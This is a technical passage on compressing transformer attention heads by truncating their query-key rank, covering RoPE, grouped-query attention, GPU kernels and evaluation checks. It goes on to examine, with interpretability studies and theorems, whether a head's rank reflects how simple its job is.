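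Choosing whole pairs is coarser than choosing singular modes, because a kept pair can't absorb information from the removed directions. At 30% compression, RAP scored 51.4 on LongBench, compared with 55.3 for the low-rank method Palu and 60.0 for the original model. At 50%, RAP scored 29 to 33, while Palu scored 48 to 50. Some recent models need the pair rule for only part of each head. GLM-4.7 rotates 64 of 128 dimensions, and Qwen3-Next rotates 64 of 256. The unrotated part has a single interaction matrix, which an SVD can truncate safely.

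The other remedy is to restore the original coordinates before rotating. The cache stores a short, unrotated key, and at each step the model expands it to length d_h, rotates it and compares it with a full-length query. We can't skip the expansion by multiplying its matrix into W_Q in advance, as we could without RoPE, because a rotation that depends on the position sits between the two matrices.

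This expansion takes a lot of arithmetic. For a layer with six query heads and two key heads of width 128, *RACE* reports that storing half-length keys and values and expanding the keys multiplies the arithmetic that grows with text length by 11.4, compared with no compression. The slowdown is usually much smaller, because the GPU often spends text generation waiting for memory rather than calculating. Xin and colleagues found that, with 30% removed, attention during generation took 112% of its original time with Palu and 77% with RAP. But *SALS* (2025) reports that rebuilding and rotating the keys takes most of the attention time at 32K tokens.

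Compressing the keys after rotation would avoid the rebuilding, but *SALS* also finds that RoPE increases the keys' variance and rank. Ha and colleagues compress unrotated keys because the directions in which keys vary depend on position after rotation, so no fixed set of directions fits them all.

A model can also avoid the conflict by design. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, as described in *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), gives each query and key a long part without RoPE and a short part with it. The heads share one cached vector for the long part, typically four times the head dimension in length, and one rotated key half the head dimension in length. The long part isn't rotated, so the model can fold each head's expansion matrix into its query. An SVD could then lower the rank of that part head by head, but the cache wouldn't shrink, because all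 heads read the same stored vector.

### Heads that share a key

With grouped-query attention, truncating each head separately may not reduce key storage. Suppose four query heads share a key of length 128 and we truncate each head's M_h separately to 32 modes. Each head then needs its own 32 key directions, so we store 4 × 32 = 128 numbers per token, as many as before.

We must therefore choose the group's key directions together. Without RoPE, we can stack the four heads' interaction matrices vertically and take the SVD of the stacked matrix. By the Eckart-Young theorem, its top r right singular vectors are the r key directions that minimise the summed squared error of the four heads. If some heads matter more, we can multiply their matrices by larger weights before stacking them.

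With RoPE, *RACE* selects dimensions in pairs. It scores each pair by summing the squared entries of the keys and of all the group's queries along that pair, and applies the same selection to every head in the group. Different key heads can keep different pairs. A query head could still ignore some of the stored directions, which would lower its own rank and save some computation but no cache memory. The memory savings therefore depend on the ranks chosen for the key heads. Llama-3-8B has eight key heads per layer and 256 in total. Sanyal and colleagues leave grouped-query attention to future work.

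### The softmax scale

A truncated head should keep dividing its scores by √d_h, not by √r_h, because truncation is meant to approximate the original scores, which were divided by √d_h. Xin and colleagues show that, with this scaling, removing a pair is exactly equivalent to setting it to zero in the full-length vectors.

Many attention routines calculate the score divisor from the length of the query they receive, so cutting a head from d_h dimensions to r_h mistakenly multiplies its scores by √(d_h/r_h). Cutting a head from 128 dimensions to 32, for example, doubles its scores. If two tokens should have scores of 2 and 0, the first should get 88% of the attention, but with doubled scores it gets 98%. The size of the error differs between heads with different ranks. If the routine doesn't accept a custom scale, multiplying each head's W_Q by √(r_h/d_h) corrects it.

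The opposite rule applies to heads trained from scratch with unequal widths. Each should use its own width, because it has no original scores to reproduce.

### Padding, and grouping heads by rank

GPUs are fastest when they process all of a layer's heads in one batch, which normally requires the heads to have equal widths. The simplest solution is to pad the narrower heads with zeros to match the widest. The zeros don't change the scores, but the GPU still stores them and multiplies by them.

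A method might assign ranks of 8, 16, 16, 24, 32, 32, 64 and 128 to a layer with eight heads of width 128. The ranks then total 320 instead of 1,024. Padding every head to 128 brings the total back to 1,024 and cancels the saving. Padding the six smallest heads to 32 and leaving the other two at 64 and 128 gives a total of 384, which keeps 91% of the saving and needs only three batches.

Widths of 32, 64, 96 and 128 are sensible choices. *Why Smaller Is Slower?* (2026) measured attention on an A100 GPU for head widths from 64 to 256 and found that the time rises in steps of 32 dimensions. A head of width 72 should therefore take about as long as one of width 96. It makes sense to restrict the allocation method to these widths from the start, because rounding up afterwards uses part of the budget on modes the method didn't select.

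A custom kernel, a low-level program that runs on the GPU, can handle ranks that don't fit into a few groups. *FDC* (2024) notes that heads of different widths give the GPU's processing units uneven amounts of work, and proposes adjusting block sizes to balance the load. *AB-Sparse* (2026) stores the heads' data one after another and keeps a list of where each head starts. Its heads differ in the number of text blocks instead of the rank, but the layout can also be used for heads of different ranks.

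Xin and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every head in a layer the same number of pairs, though the pairs themselves can differ between heads. Still, fewer dimensions don't guarantee a faster model. One memory-saving version of RAP generated 20.5 tokens per second for a single text, while the original model generated 34.5. They attribute the slowdown to the lack of a fused attention kernel, which would combine several steps without writing intermediate results to memory.

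### One decomposition per head, or one for all heads

A method that rebuilds keys can factor each head's part of W_K separately or factor the whole matrix at once. Bhatnagar and colleagues compare the resources each approach needs. Let l be the number of cached tokens, h the number of heads and c the fraction of dimensions kept.

- The joint version stores c·h·d_h numbers per token and expands them to h·d_h, which takes l·c·h²·d_h² multiplications.
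- The per-head version expands c·d_h numbers to d_h in each of h heads, which takes l·c·h·d_h².

The joint version takes h times as many multiplications as the per-head version, where h is the number of heads. With 32 heads of width 128 and a quarter of the dimensions kept, it takes 4.2 million multiplications per cached token, compared with 131,000 for the per-head version. If the ranks differ, the per-head version takes l·d_h times the sum of the ranks, where l is the number of cached tokens and d_h is the head width. In principle, then, unequal ranks take no more multiplications than equal ranks with the same total.

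For the same total rank, the joint version approximates W_K at least as well as the per-head version. Per-head approximations placed side by side form a matrix of at most that rank, which the joint version could also produce. Bhatnagar and colleagues found that joint decomposition of both keys and values was the most accurate and the slowest. STAR-KV therefore decomposes the keys head by head and the values jointly. RoPE doesn't affect the values, so the model can fold their expansion into the output matrix.

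They also wrote kernels that expand, rotate and compare the keys in one pass. The table gives the speed of attention in LLaMA-2-7B relative to PyTorch's standard routine, with 75% of the cache removed.

| Text length | GPU | Low rank only | With 4-bit storage | Baseline time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | RTX 4090 | 2.6× | 2.2× | Measured |
| 16K | RTX 4090 | 3.3× | 3.5× | Measured |
| 32K | RTX 4090 | about 4× | 4.9× | Estimated |
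| 64K | RTX 4090 | – | 6.9× | Estimated |
| 128K | RTX Pro 6000 | 2.9× | 4.3× | Measured |

The largest speedups rely on an estimate, because the uncompressed cache didn't fit in the RTX 4090's memory at 32K tokens or more. At 16K tokens, the whole model's throughput rose by a factor of about 3.1, from 18.0 tokens per second with one text to 56.6 with eight, but much of this gain came from processing more texts at once. None of these tests compares unequal ranks with equal ones, so they don't show how much the uneven workload reduces speed.

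For models that can run directly at the reduced width, *RACE* reports 1.79 times the throughput on Llama-3.2-3B with half the cache removed and 256K-token prompts. All heads in that compressed model have the same width. Ha and colleagues report 1.79 to 1.89 times for the attention computation alone at rank 16, but no timing for a whole model.

### A procedure for checking the ranks

Someone who has chosen per-head ranks and built the model can check the result in this order:

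1. Test the code. First keep every mode and confirm that the outputs match the original model's, which rules out rotation in the wrong coordinates. Then remove some pairs and compare the result with full-length vectors in which the same pairs are zero. This catches a wrong softmax scale or wrong frequencies, which the full-rank test can miss because both depend on the new width.
2. Compare with a uniform baseline that has the same total rank, directions, calibration data and retraining. This rules out the possibility that any division of the total would have worked as well. Use one baseline that divides the total equally across the model, and another that keeps each layer's total and divides it equally among the layer's heads. Only the second isolates differences between heads.
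3. Shuffle the chosen ranks among the heads of each layer, let each head keep its best modes up to its new rank, and repeat any retraining. Several shuffles give a range of scores. If the chosen ranks don't beat that range, the method hasn't identified which heads need more modes.
4. Measure both attention and task performance. For each head, feed the original layer inputs to the original and truncated versions and calculate the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their attention weights. Then test the complete model on short and long texts.
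5. Repeat the whole process with new calibration data and new seeds, and record the ranks as well as the scores. This rules out a lucky sample or training run.

In the earlier two-head example, the chosen ranks of 1 and 3 left an error of 22, equal ranks left 34, and shuffling the chosen ranks by swapping them left 49. When each extra mode helps less than the one before, shuffled ranks do worse than equal ranks on average, so a useful method should beat equal ranks as well as the shuffles.

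Attention divergence and task scores can disagree, so it helps to check both. A large change in attention may be harmless if the tokens involved have similar value vectors, and a task score can miss damage to an ability the task doesn't need. In Xin and colleagues' tests, KVPruner's broken pairs lowered average accuracy on short multiple-choice questions from 67.7% to 59.4%, but its LongBench score fell from 60.0 to 3.4. With RoPE, it helps to report divergence separately for near and distant tokens, since an average can hide a failure at long range.

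Repeated runs matter most when the differences are small. Ha and colleagues ran two versions of KV-COBRA with five seeds each on LLaMA-3.1-8B at half a bit per dimension. Perplexity averaged 31.2 (standard deviation 2.2) for one and 37.3 (standard deviation 6.4) for the other, so a single run of each could easily have reversed the order. Xin and colleagues advise allowing for about half a point of variation in perplexity in any single run of theirs.

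Published work often includes an equal-rank comparison and some test of different calibration data, but it seldom keeps each layer's total rank fixed. None of the methods described so far appears to include the shuffled control. Stability tests tend to report accuracy instead of the ranks of individual heads. For example, Sanyal and colleagues drew five calibration sets for DistilBERT and found that accuracy after truncating the flagged layers varied by only 0.14 points, but this doesn't show whether each head kept the same rank.

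Bhatnagar and colleagues compared the key ranks learned for LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B and found that they differed by only 3.2% of the head dimension on average. The two models have different numbers of key heads and were trained separately, so a head in one has no natural counterpart in the other. The close agreement would make sense if the ranks depended mostly on the layer and differed little between heads within it. The shuffle is worth running because, in that case, shuffling the ranks within layers would change almost nothing.

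## Why a simple job can need a high rank

Even when a head's rank passes these checks, it doesn't reliably show how complicated the head's job is. Some jobs that take one line to describe need many modes, and a head with one or two modes can do several unrelated jobs. Someone trying to understand a model therefore can't assume that the low-rank heads will be the easy ones.

### Three ways to measure a head's simplicity

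A head could count as simple because a short rule predicts where it attends, because it responds to few features of its input, or because it serves few tasks.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, measured how well a short rule fits a head's attention. They gave a language model a summary of each head's attention on simple stories and asked it for a Python program that predicts the attention from the text alone. To score a program, they took the real and predicted attention weights for every pair of tokens, added up the smaller of the two weights across all pairs, and divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a token gives 80% of its attention to the first token and the program predicts 100%, the smaller weights sum to 0.8 and the larger ones to 1.2, so the score is 0.67.

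The average score was 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in a Llama model with three billion parameters when each head could use the best program written for any head in its model. A head with a low score may still follow a short rule, because the search often misses good ones. In TinyLlama, for example, 99.9% of heads got a better fit from a program written for a different head. The length of a rule also depends on which tools the program can call. These programs could call a grammar parser, so "attend from each verb to its object" takes only a few lines of code, even though the parser itself is complex.

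Researchers count features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a token vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are the features, and many correspond to a recognisable property, such as "Canadian city". *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar et al., 2025) substitutes these sums into the attention score. The score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each token, so researchers can count the pairs that matter. For most of the heads' output features in GPT-2 small, about 100 rules such as "an earlier 'if' and a current 'then'" were enough to predict when the feature is active. Features in later layers generally needed more rules.

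Few heads seem to be simple, judging by how many tasks each one does. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines the ten output features most strongly linked to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two tasks. This may be an overestimate, because features that look unrelated can share a more abstract purpose. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) also reports heads in translation models that serve several relations between words.

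Five types of head make useful test cases:

| Head type | Where a token attends | What the head must tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| First-token (attention sink) | The first token of the text | The first token from the rest |
| Previous-token | The token just before it | Neighbouring positions |
| Syntactic | A grammatical partner, such as a verb's subject | Grammatical roles |
| Induction | The token that followed an earlier copy of the current one | Every token in the vocabulary |
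| Retrieval | The relevant passage in a long text | Many possible subjects |

A head can be simple by one measure and complex by another. A copying induction head follows a one-line rule and does a single task, but it responds to as many features as there are tokens to copy. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 that does three unrelated things. It attends from the end of a year to its beginning (from "776" to "1" in 1776), from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from one line break to an earlier one. A program with three short clauses would cover most of this behaviour, so the head is fairly simple by rule fit but not by task count.

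### The argument that simple heads have low rank

The intuition that simple heads should have low rank combines four claims:

1. A short rule describes where a simple head attends.
2. A short rule depends on only a few properties of the two tokens.
3. Each property that the head compares takes about one mode.
4. Training gives a head no more modes than its job needs.

Yao and Wang (2026) argue in *Thin Keys, Full Values* that choosing among N categories of tokens takes a number of dimensions that grows only with log N. If so, even a head that must distinguish many categories could have a low query-key rank.

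One can test the two middle claims by constructing a head by hand to do a given job and counting its modes, but testing the claim about training requires trained heads.

### Jobs that take one or two modes

A first-token head fits the argument perfectly. Suppose every token has component 1 along some direction u, and only the first token has component 1 along another direction v, while the others have 0. A single mode with directions u and v and strength s gives the first token a score of s and every other token a score of 0. In a text of n tokens, the first token's share of the attention is

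e^s / (e^s + n − 1)

With 1,000 tokens, the first token gets 99% of the attention if its score is s = 11.5 higher than the others. If the model adds biases to its queries, the rank of M_h can be zero, because the query bias can raise the first token's score on its own.

A syntactic head can also have very low rank. One mode can match verbs with nouns. To score nouns higher when they agree with the verb in number, the head needs a second mode, along which plural words have component +1 and singular words −1. The product of their components is +1 when the two words agree and −1 when they don't. Finding the verb's actual subject among the nouns that agree is harder, but earlier layers can do this and mark the subject in its token vector, so that the head only has to match the mark.

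So a rule about the visible words can look complicated even though the head's own comparison is simple. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written features related to Zambia into the vector for "a", and the later head responds to a mismatch between places. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

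### Position can come from RoPE

A previous-token head has to compare positions, which sounds as if it should take many modes. With RoPE it can take one. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, describe a head in which every token has the same key, and the query is that key rotated by one position. RoPE's own rotation then lines up the query with the key one place back. If each rotary pair has equal weight, the score at distance D is proportional to the average of

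cos(θ_j (D − 1))

over the pairs, where θ_j is the frequency of pair j. It is highest at D = 1. In the language model Gemma 7B, they found heads that come close to this design and rely mainly on the fastest-rotating pairs.

Since every token has the same query and the same key, W_Q and W_K only need to read a component that all tokens share, so M_h has rank 1 however many rotary pairs the head uses. The head still needs several pairs. A pair that rotates by 1 radian per token gives a relative score of 1 at distance 1 and 0.96 at distance 7, so that pair alone would barely distinguish the two distances. In a head of width 128 with the usual RoPE base of 10,000, the next two pairs rotate by 0.87 and 0.75 radians per token, and including them lowers the average score at distance 7 to about 0.4. Removing rotary pairs could therefore ruin a head even when its M_h has rank 1.

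Without any position encoding, a head can't do this job. Barbero and colleagues prove this using repeated tokens. Two identical tokens have identical keys, so the head can't prefer the nearer one. Models such as GPT-2 instead add a position vector to each token, so M_h has to compare the positions. Suppose the vector for position p contains cos(θp) and sin(θp) for each of three frequencies θ. Computing the same scores as the RoPE head then takes two modes per frequency, or six in total. That is six times the RoPE head's rank, for the same rule and attention pattern.

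### Finding an earlier copy of a token

The rule for a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token can also be described in one line, but it depends on more than a few token properties. To recognize whether two tokens are the same, the head must distinguish every token in the vocabulary from all the others.

Suppose a head of rank r gives each of 10,000 tokens a random code of r numbers, scaled to length 1, and uses it as both query and key. The dot product of a code with itself is 1. The dot product of two different codes is usually close to zero, with a typical size of 1/√r, but with 10,000 tokens some will match the current one by chance. The largest chance match is roughly

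√(2 ln(10,000) / r)

which is 0.54 for r = 64 and 1.07 for r = 16. Codes of length 1 can't actually match by more than 1. The formula treats the matches as normally distributed, which makes it too high, especially for small r. A more exact calculation gives about 0.45 and 0.8. At rank 16, then, some wrong token looks almost as good as a true copy.

How much this matters depends on the size of the scores. Suppose a true copy scores 10 and the text contains 1,000 other distinct tokens. The copy gets about 91% of the attention with r = 64, but only about 59% with r = 16. Doubling all the scores raises the share at r = 16 to about 99%. In principle, even rank 2 would work, with 10,000 codes spaced evenly around a circle. But neighbouring codes would be so similar that a true copy would need a score of about 25 million to beat them by 5, and the slightest noise in the token vectors would make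 the head pick the wrong token. A high rank lets the head do this job with moderate scores and noisy inputs.

Yao and Wang's logarithm also leaves out the factor that multiplies it, which can be large. The required rank does grow slowly, since squaring the vocabulary size only doubles the rank needed for a given chance match. But for a vocabulary of 10,000, whose natural logarithm is only 9.2, keeping the largest chance match below 0.3 requires about 205 dimensions by the formula above, more than most heads have.

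The modes of such a head are also about equally strong. If the 10,000 token vectors are perpendicular, the 64 singular values of M_h all lie within about 17% of their average, and a 90% energy threshold would keep roughly 56 of them. Methods that set ranks from singular values would therefore give this head one of the highest ranks in the model.

An induction head makes the same comparison, shifted by one place. An earlier previous-token head copies each token's identity into the next token's vector, and the induction head attends to a token whose predecessor matches the current one. Some induction heads use a looser match. Luger and colleagues describe one that responds to rhyme in poetry, attending from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". This rule is harder to write as a program than exact copying, but the head may need fewer modes because there are far fewer vowel sounds than tokens.

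### The nearest-neighbour theorem

Random codes show that one way of doing a simple job needs a fairly high rank. *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, ICLR 2025) proves the stronger result that, for a related job, no low-rank design works well unless the layer has a great many heads.

The job is to find the nearest neighbour. Given a query point y and several other points, all at distance 1 from the origin of a d-dimensional space, the layer must output the point closest to y. For points of length 1,

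‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 x · y

so the closest point is the one with the largest dot product with y. A single head does this if M_h is the identity matrix times a large constant, which makes softmax give nearly all the attention to the highest score. This M_h has rank d, and all its singular values are equal.

A head of rank r sees the points only through r numbers each, so it can't use any difference between them that lies in the other directions. With two points to choose from, a random rank-1 head is right only slightly more than half the time, by a margin of order 1/√d. Adding more heads helps surprisingly little. If the average squared error has to be below a constant divided by d + 1, and r is at most d − 3, the number of heads must exceed a constant times

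2^(d − (r+1) log₂(2d/r))

With d = 512 and r = 64, the exponent is 252, but at r = d/2 it is −2 and the bound no longer rules anything out.

For this job, the required number of heads is therefore exponential only when the layer must be very accurate. At a fixed relative error ε, it grows roughly like (d/r)^(1/ε), which is a polynomial in d/r. Amsel and colleagues do prove an exponential bound at fixed error, but for a more complicated job that combines more than 2d² nearest-neighbour searches. That bound does not apply to layers with exponentially large output weights.

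The theorem covers RoPE and other common position encodings, because it lets each head calculate its attention in any way from the full query and r numbers per key. But it assumes a single attention layer, two perpendicular points, and inputs spread evenly in all directions. Text consists of discrete tokens, whose vectors favour some directions over others. If the vectors that reach a head vary mainly along 50 directions, 50 modes might be enough, even in a model with d = 4,096.

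Depth can also make up for low rank. Amsel and colleagues show that a two-layer model can choose between two points using rank-1 heads, and that the number of heads grows only as d³/ε². Each head in the first layer votes for a point, and the second layer finds the majority. They suspect that no low-rank model of fixed size can do this for every number of points, but they haven't proved it.

In experiments with d = 64 and 16 points, the task was to find the farthest point rather than the nearest, since each point would otherwise be its own nearest neighbour. A one-layer model with a single head of rank 64 learned this accurately, while one with 128 heads of rank 32 failed. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, reports that the interaction matrices in the successful one-layer models were very close to the identity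 times a large negative number. These heads follow a rule that takes one line to write, yet their singular values are nearly equal, which directly contradicts the idea that a simple job leads to a low rank. However, the data had no preferred directions, so the heads could not do the task with fewer modes.

A more recent theorem looks similar but concerns a different kind of rank, the number of features in linear attention, which replaces softmax's exponential with a dot product of feature vectors. *Three Tokens Force Exponential Feature Rank in Nonnegative Kernel Attention* (Opazo, 2026) shows that linear attention needs exponentially many features in m to find the smallest overlap between an m-bit token and the tokens in a three-token text. Ordinary softmax attention can do the same task with scores of rank m.

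### How many pairs a layer can store

Finding copies or neighbours requires a general rule, but heads may also have to remember particular pairs, such as which capital belongs to which country. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) calculates how much query-key width a layer needs for this. Each of N items has a fixed vector of length d, and a list contains E ordered pairs of items. Whichever items appear in a text, the layer must detect which of them form a pair on the list. The budget K is the sum of the heads' query-key widths.

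A counting argument gives a minimum. W_Q and W_K together contain 2dK weights. If each weight can store only a few bits, the layer can represent only so many different lists, and to handle every possible list of E pairs, K must be at least of order

(E/d) log(N²/E)

A longer list of facts needs a larger total rank, which supports part of the original intuition. But complexity here means how much the layer has to memorise, not how long the rule is. The rule "attend to copies of the current token" also amounts to a list of N pairs, each token with itself, but the layer doesn't have to store that list because it can use the same projection for queries and keys. A single head whose width grows with log N is then enough, even if N is much larger than d.

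For an arbitrary list in which each item has one partner, the width needed depends on how much the vectors overlap. If all N vectors are perpendicular, which requires d to be at least N, one head with a width proportional to log N is enough. Adler gives each partner a random code, which the head looks up much as the copy-finding head above does. If N is larger than d, the vectors overlap, and each item's query picks up traces of the other items' codes. This interference grows with the number of items a head handles.

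Dividing the items among N/d heads keeps the interference small. Each head then needs a width proportional to log N, for a total of order (N/d) log N, which matches the minimum. In the same construction, a single head needs a width of order (N/d)² log N. With eight times as many items as dimensions, the single head needs about eight times the total width of the divided heads, ignoring constants. Adler acknowledges that a better single-head design might exist. These figures are for a simplified layer that takes the highest score from any head. With softmax, the construction needs an extra factor of log N.

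In experiments with 64 to 512 items, the minimum total width needed closely followed (N/d) log N. The best heads were narrow, with widths between 5 and 24 and a median of 11. Adler also trained a full transformer layer on a two-step lookup, using GPT-2's token vectors for 6,144 common tokens. At a total width of 512, models with several heads reached nearly perfect accuracy, while single-head runs either failed completely or reached only about 81%.

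This differs from Amsel and colleagues' finding that one wide head beats many narrow ones because the jobs are different. A fixed list can be split among heads, with each handling some items and ignoring the rest. In Amsel and colleagues' nearest-neighbour task, the inputs can be anywhere on a sphere, so there is no list to split, and every comparison uses all d dimensions. Syntactic heads and heads that link countries with capitals seem closer to Adler's setting. A retrieval head that must match any question with any passage may be closer to the nearest-neighbour task.

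### A low-rank head with unrelated jobs

Adler's construction is also an example of the opposite mismatch, a low-rank head with a complicated job. Each head handles about d arbitrary pairs, although its width is only a modest multiple of log N. With d = 768, a complete description of one head would be a list of about 768 pairs that need not have anything in common.

Even a single mode can combine two unrelated jobs. Suppose a head should attend from closing brackets to opening brackets, and from verbs to nouns. Give closing brackets a query component of +1 and verbs −1, and give opening brackets a key component of +1 and nouns −1. The products are:

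| | Opening bracket | Noun |
|---|---|---|
| Closing bracket | +1 | −1 |
| Verb | −1 | +1 |

The head does both jobs without confusing them, and M_h has rank 1. With two modes it can do three such jobs, if their codes point 120 degrees apart. Each code then has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with the others. With more modes and some tolerance for chance matches, the number of jobs can grow much faster than the rank. The single query direction in the table would be hard to name because it contrasts brackets with verbs, even though the head looks very simple from its singular values alone.

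In the Claude Haiku 3.5 head that handles years, long words and line breaks, M_h might still have a high rank even though the three behaviours form separate clusters in the first few principal components of the head's queries and of its keys. Directions with little variance can still affect the scores, and each behaviour may need several modes. For example, the head attends strongly within the years 1000 to 1986 but not within later ones, a limit that Luger and colleagues found only by testing one year after another.

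Luger and colleagues describe a head that helps the model select answers to multiple-choice questions. The same head also attends to relevant content in dialogues and sentiment classification, using different features each time. Their best guess is that the head does one general job that may need a high rank. But they also found that its key projection maps several nearly perpendicular features for "relevant content" to similar directions. Merging features this way could mean the head needs fewer modes, so its rank is hard to guess without computing the singular values of M_h.

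## Whether low-rank heads in trained models are the simple ones

The hand-built examples show that a head can need a high rank for a simple job or only a low rank for a complicated one. They don't show how often either happens in trained models. If such cases are rare, a low rank could still be a useful sign that a head is simple.

A direct test would measure the query-key rank of every head in a model, work out separately what each head does, and compare the two. Most of the available studies either measure ranks or identify roles, but not both, so the evidence on whether low-rank heads are the simple ones is indirect. Raza and colleagues computed ranks for every head they compressed but didn't identify the heads' roles. Luger and colleagues investigated what several heads do but didn't report those heads' ranks.

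Yang and colleagues' experiment on long texts comes closest to testing whether low-rank heads do simpler jobs. The heads with low effective rank most needed to see distant tokens. Attention sinks can't explain this, since the restricted heads could still see the first 128 tokens. If the low-rank heads were retrieving relevant passages, which is one of the less simple jobs, the result counts against a link between low rank and simplicity. But this difference nearly vanished when Yang and colleagues measured rank differently, and they chose which heads to restrict by rank, not by known role.

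### Two heads with opposite needs

HASA uses truncated heads to choose blocks of text. Raza and colleagues varied the rank and block size for two heads and measured recall, the share of full attention's weight that fell on the selected tokens.

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall after truncation | 95.1% at rank 64 | 99.2% at rank 8 |
| Recall with 128-token blocks | 95.2% | 59% |

Head B needs far fewer modes than Head A, but it loses much more when HASA groups neighbouring tokens into large blocks. So a low-rank head can still have fine-grained attention. The rank limits how many properties of a token the head can compare, while the best block size depends on where the tokens with those properties are.

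For example, a head that attends to every opening bracket may need only one mode, but the brackets could be anywhere in the text. Suppose 64 of them are spread evenly over 32,768 tokens, and HASA can select 1,024 tokens. With blocks of eight tokens, it can select 128 blocks, enough to cover every bracket. With blocks of 128, it can select only eight blocks, which cover eight brackets. A head that attends to the passage about a particular subject could instead need many modes to recognise the subject but only a few large blocks to cover the passage. Heads A and B may work like this, but their roles are unknown.

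The comparison covers only two heads, chosen by Raza and colleagues to illustrate the range of needs, so it doesn't show how common either pattern is. High recall at rank 8 doesn't mean that Head B could run at rank 8, because HASA uses the truncated scores only to select blocks. Raza and colleagues prove that the selection stays the same if the gap between the lowest-scoring selected block and the highest-scoring rejected one is more than twice the largest error. For example, if two blocks score 10 and 4, an error of up to 2 in each can't change their order. But if those were the scores of two tokens in ordinary attention, the same errors could change the ratio of their weights by a factor of e⁴, or about 55.

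### A readable subspace is not a low-rank head

Some parts of a head's query-key space are both low-rank and easy to interpret. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for the directions a head uses to match one chosen property, such as the category of a word:

1. Collect queries, along with keys that match each query on the property and keys that don't, keeping everything else as similar as possible.
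2. For the matching pairs, average the product of every query coordinate with every key coordinate. This gives a table C⁺ with d_h rows and columns.
3. Do the same for the non-matching pairs to get C⁻, and compute the difference ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻.
4. Take the SVD of ΔC and count the singular values needed to hold 99% of its energy.

A test of the method used small trained heads that had to match two properties whose true ranks were known. The method recovered both ranks when the head had enough dimensions for the two properties together. When the head had too few, it represented the properties in overlapping directions, and the method no longer separated them correctly.

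They then applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose heads have 128 dimensions. One set of prompts listed items from several categories and asked for one category. Another listed nine objects and the box each was in, then asked which box held a particular object. A head can find the right box from the object's position in the list or from the object's identity.

| Property | Rank of ΔC |
|---|---|
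| One category, such as fruit | 1 |
| Place in the list | usually 2 or 3 |
| Identity of the object | usually 9 or 10 |

The rank of 1 for a category is less informative than it looks. All the prompts for the fruit category ask for fruit, so their queries are probably similar. If the queries were identical, ΔC would be the outer product of that query and the difference between the average fruit key and the average other key. It would then have rank 1 even if the head needs many directions to tell all the categories apart.

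The result for place in the list is more meaningful because the queries cover nine places, so differences between the average vectors alone could have produced a rank of up to eight. The higher rank for identity also fits the earlier argument that a head needs more modes to distinguish many possible tokens. This rank levels off as the number of objects grows, but finding the box for a given object still takes several times as many dimensions as finding the box in a given place.

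The rank of ΔC can also include directions that don't affect attention. If its singular values are s_i, with query directions u_i and key directions v_i, the average score of matching pairs exceeds that of non-matching pairs by

s_1 (u_1 · v_1) + s_2 (u_2 · v_2) + …

before the division by √d_h. A component whose two directions are perpendicular adds nothing to this gap, however large its singular value.

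To check that the directions matter, Lee and colleagues swapped only the parts of two tokens' keys that lay in the subspace. For five categories together, swapping a five-dimensional subspace moved much more attention than swapping a random subspace of the same size, but not all of it. In the box task, swapping either the place or the identity subspace moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

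These subspaces therefore affect where the head attends, but they don't account for everything it computes. In one example, Lee and colleagues split each score into a part from place, a part from identity and a nonzero remainder. Suppose a head has rank 64 and uses 12 dimensions for the box task. The other 52 might add nearly the same amount to every box's score. A test on box prompts would then miss them, even though they could determine where the head attends in a poem or a piece of code.

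Two heads that Luger and colleagues investigated show why narrow prompts can mislead. None of the examples that most strongly activate the multiple-choice head are multiple-choice questions. The head that responds to mismatched places was tested on 185 sentences that listed four of a country's cities and one foreign city. The country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities 98% of the time. In ordinary text the pattern was much less clear, and some of the examples that activated the head most strongly had nothing to do with places.

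Luger and colleagues suggest that most of the basic operations in attention may have a rank of 2 to 6, although some may need a rank close to the full head dimension. They present this as a possibility and do not measure it. Even if they are right, a head that combines many such operations could have a high rank.

### One head, several jobs

If heads combine several operations, it may be more useful to separate those operations before comparing rank with simplicity. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to do this with Lorsa (Low-Rank Sparse Attention), which replaces an attention layer with thousands of small units that can each write in only one direction. Training makes the units' combined output match the original layer's. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace a layer's 12 heads, but only the 64 most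 active contribute at each token.

Many of the units have a narrow function. One predicts "you" when the current word came just before "you" earlier in the text. Two of Pythia's original heads, both induction heads, contribute almost equally to this unit. About 25% of the units that were found draw on several original heads. He and colleagues also cite earlier work on heads that continue sequences, such as Monday to Tuesday, as well as handling acronyms, copying and greater-than comparisons. Heads and functions therefore don't always correspond one to one, so a head's rank needn't match the rank of any single function.

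Lorsa also provides some evidence that narrow jobs need more than one or two modes. He and colleagues would have preferred one-dimensional queries and keys, but performance dropped as they reduced the query-key dimension, most severely once it was smaller than in the original heads. They therefore kept 64 dimensions for Pythia-160M and 128 for Llama-3.1-8B. They reason that even a narrow unit may need several dimensions. An induction unit, for example, may have to recognise many different previous tokens.

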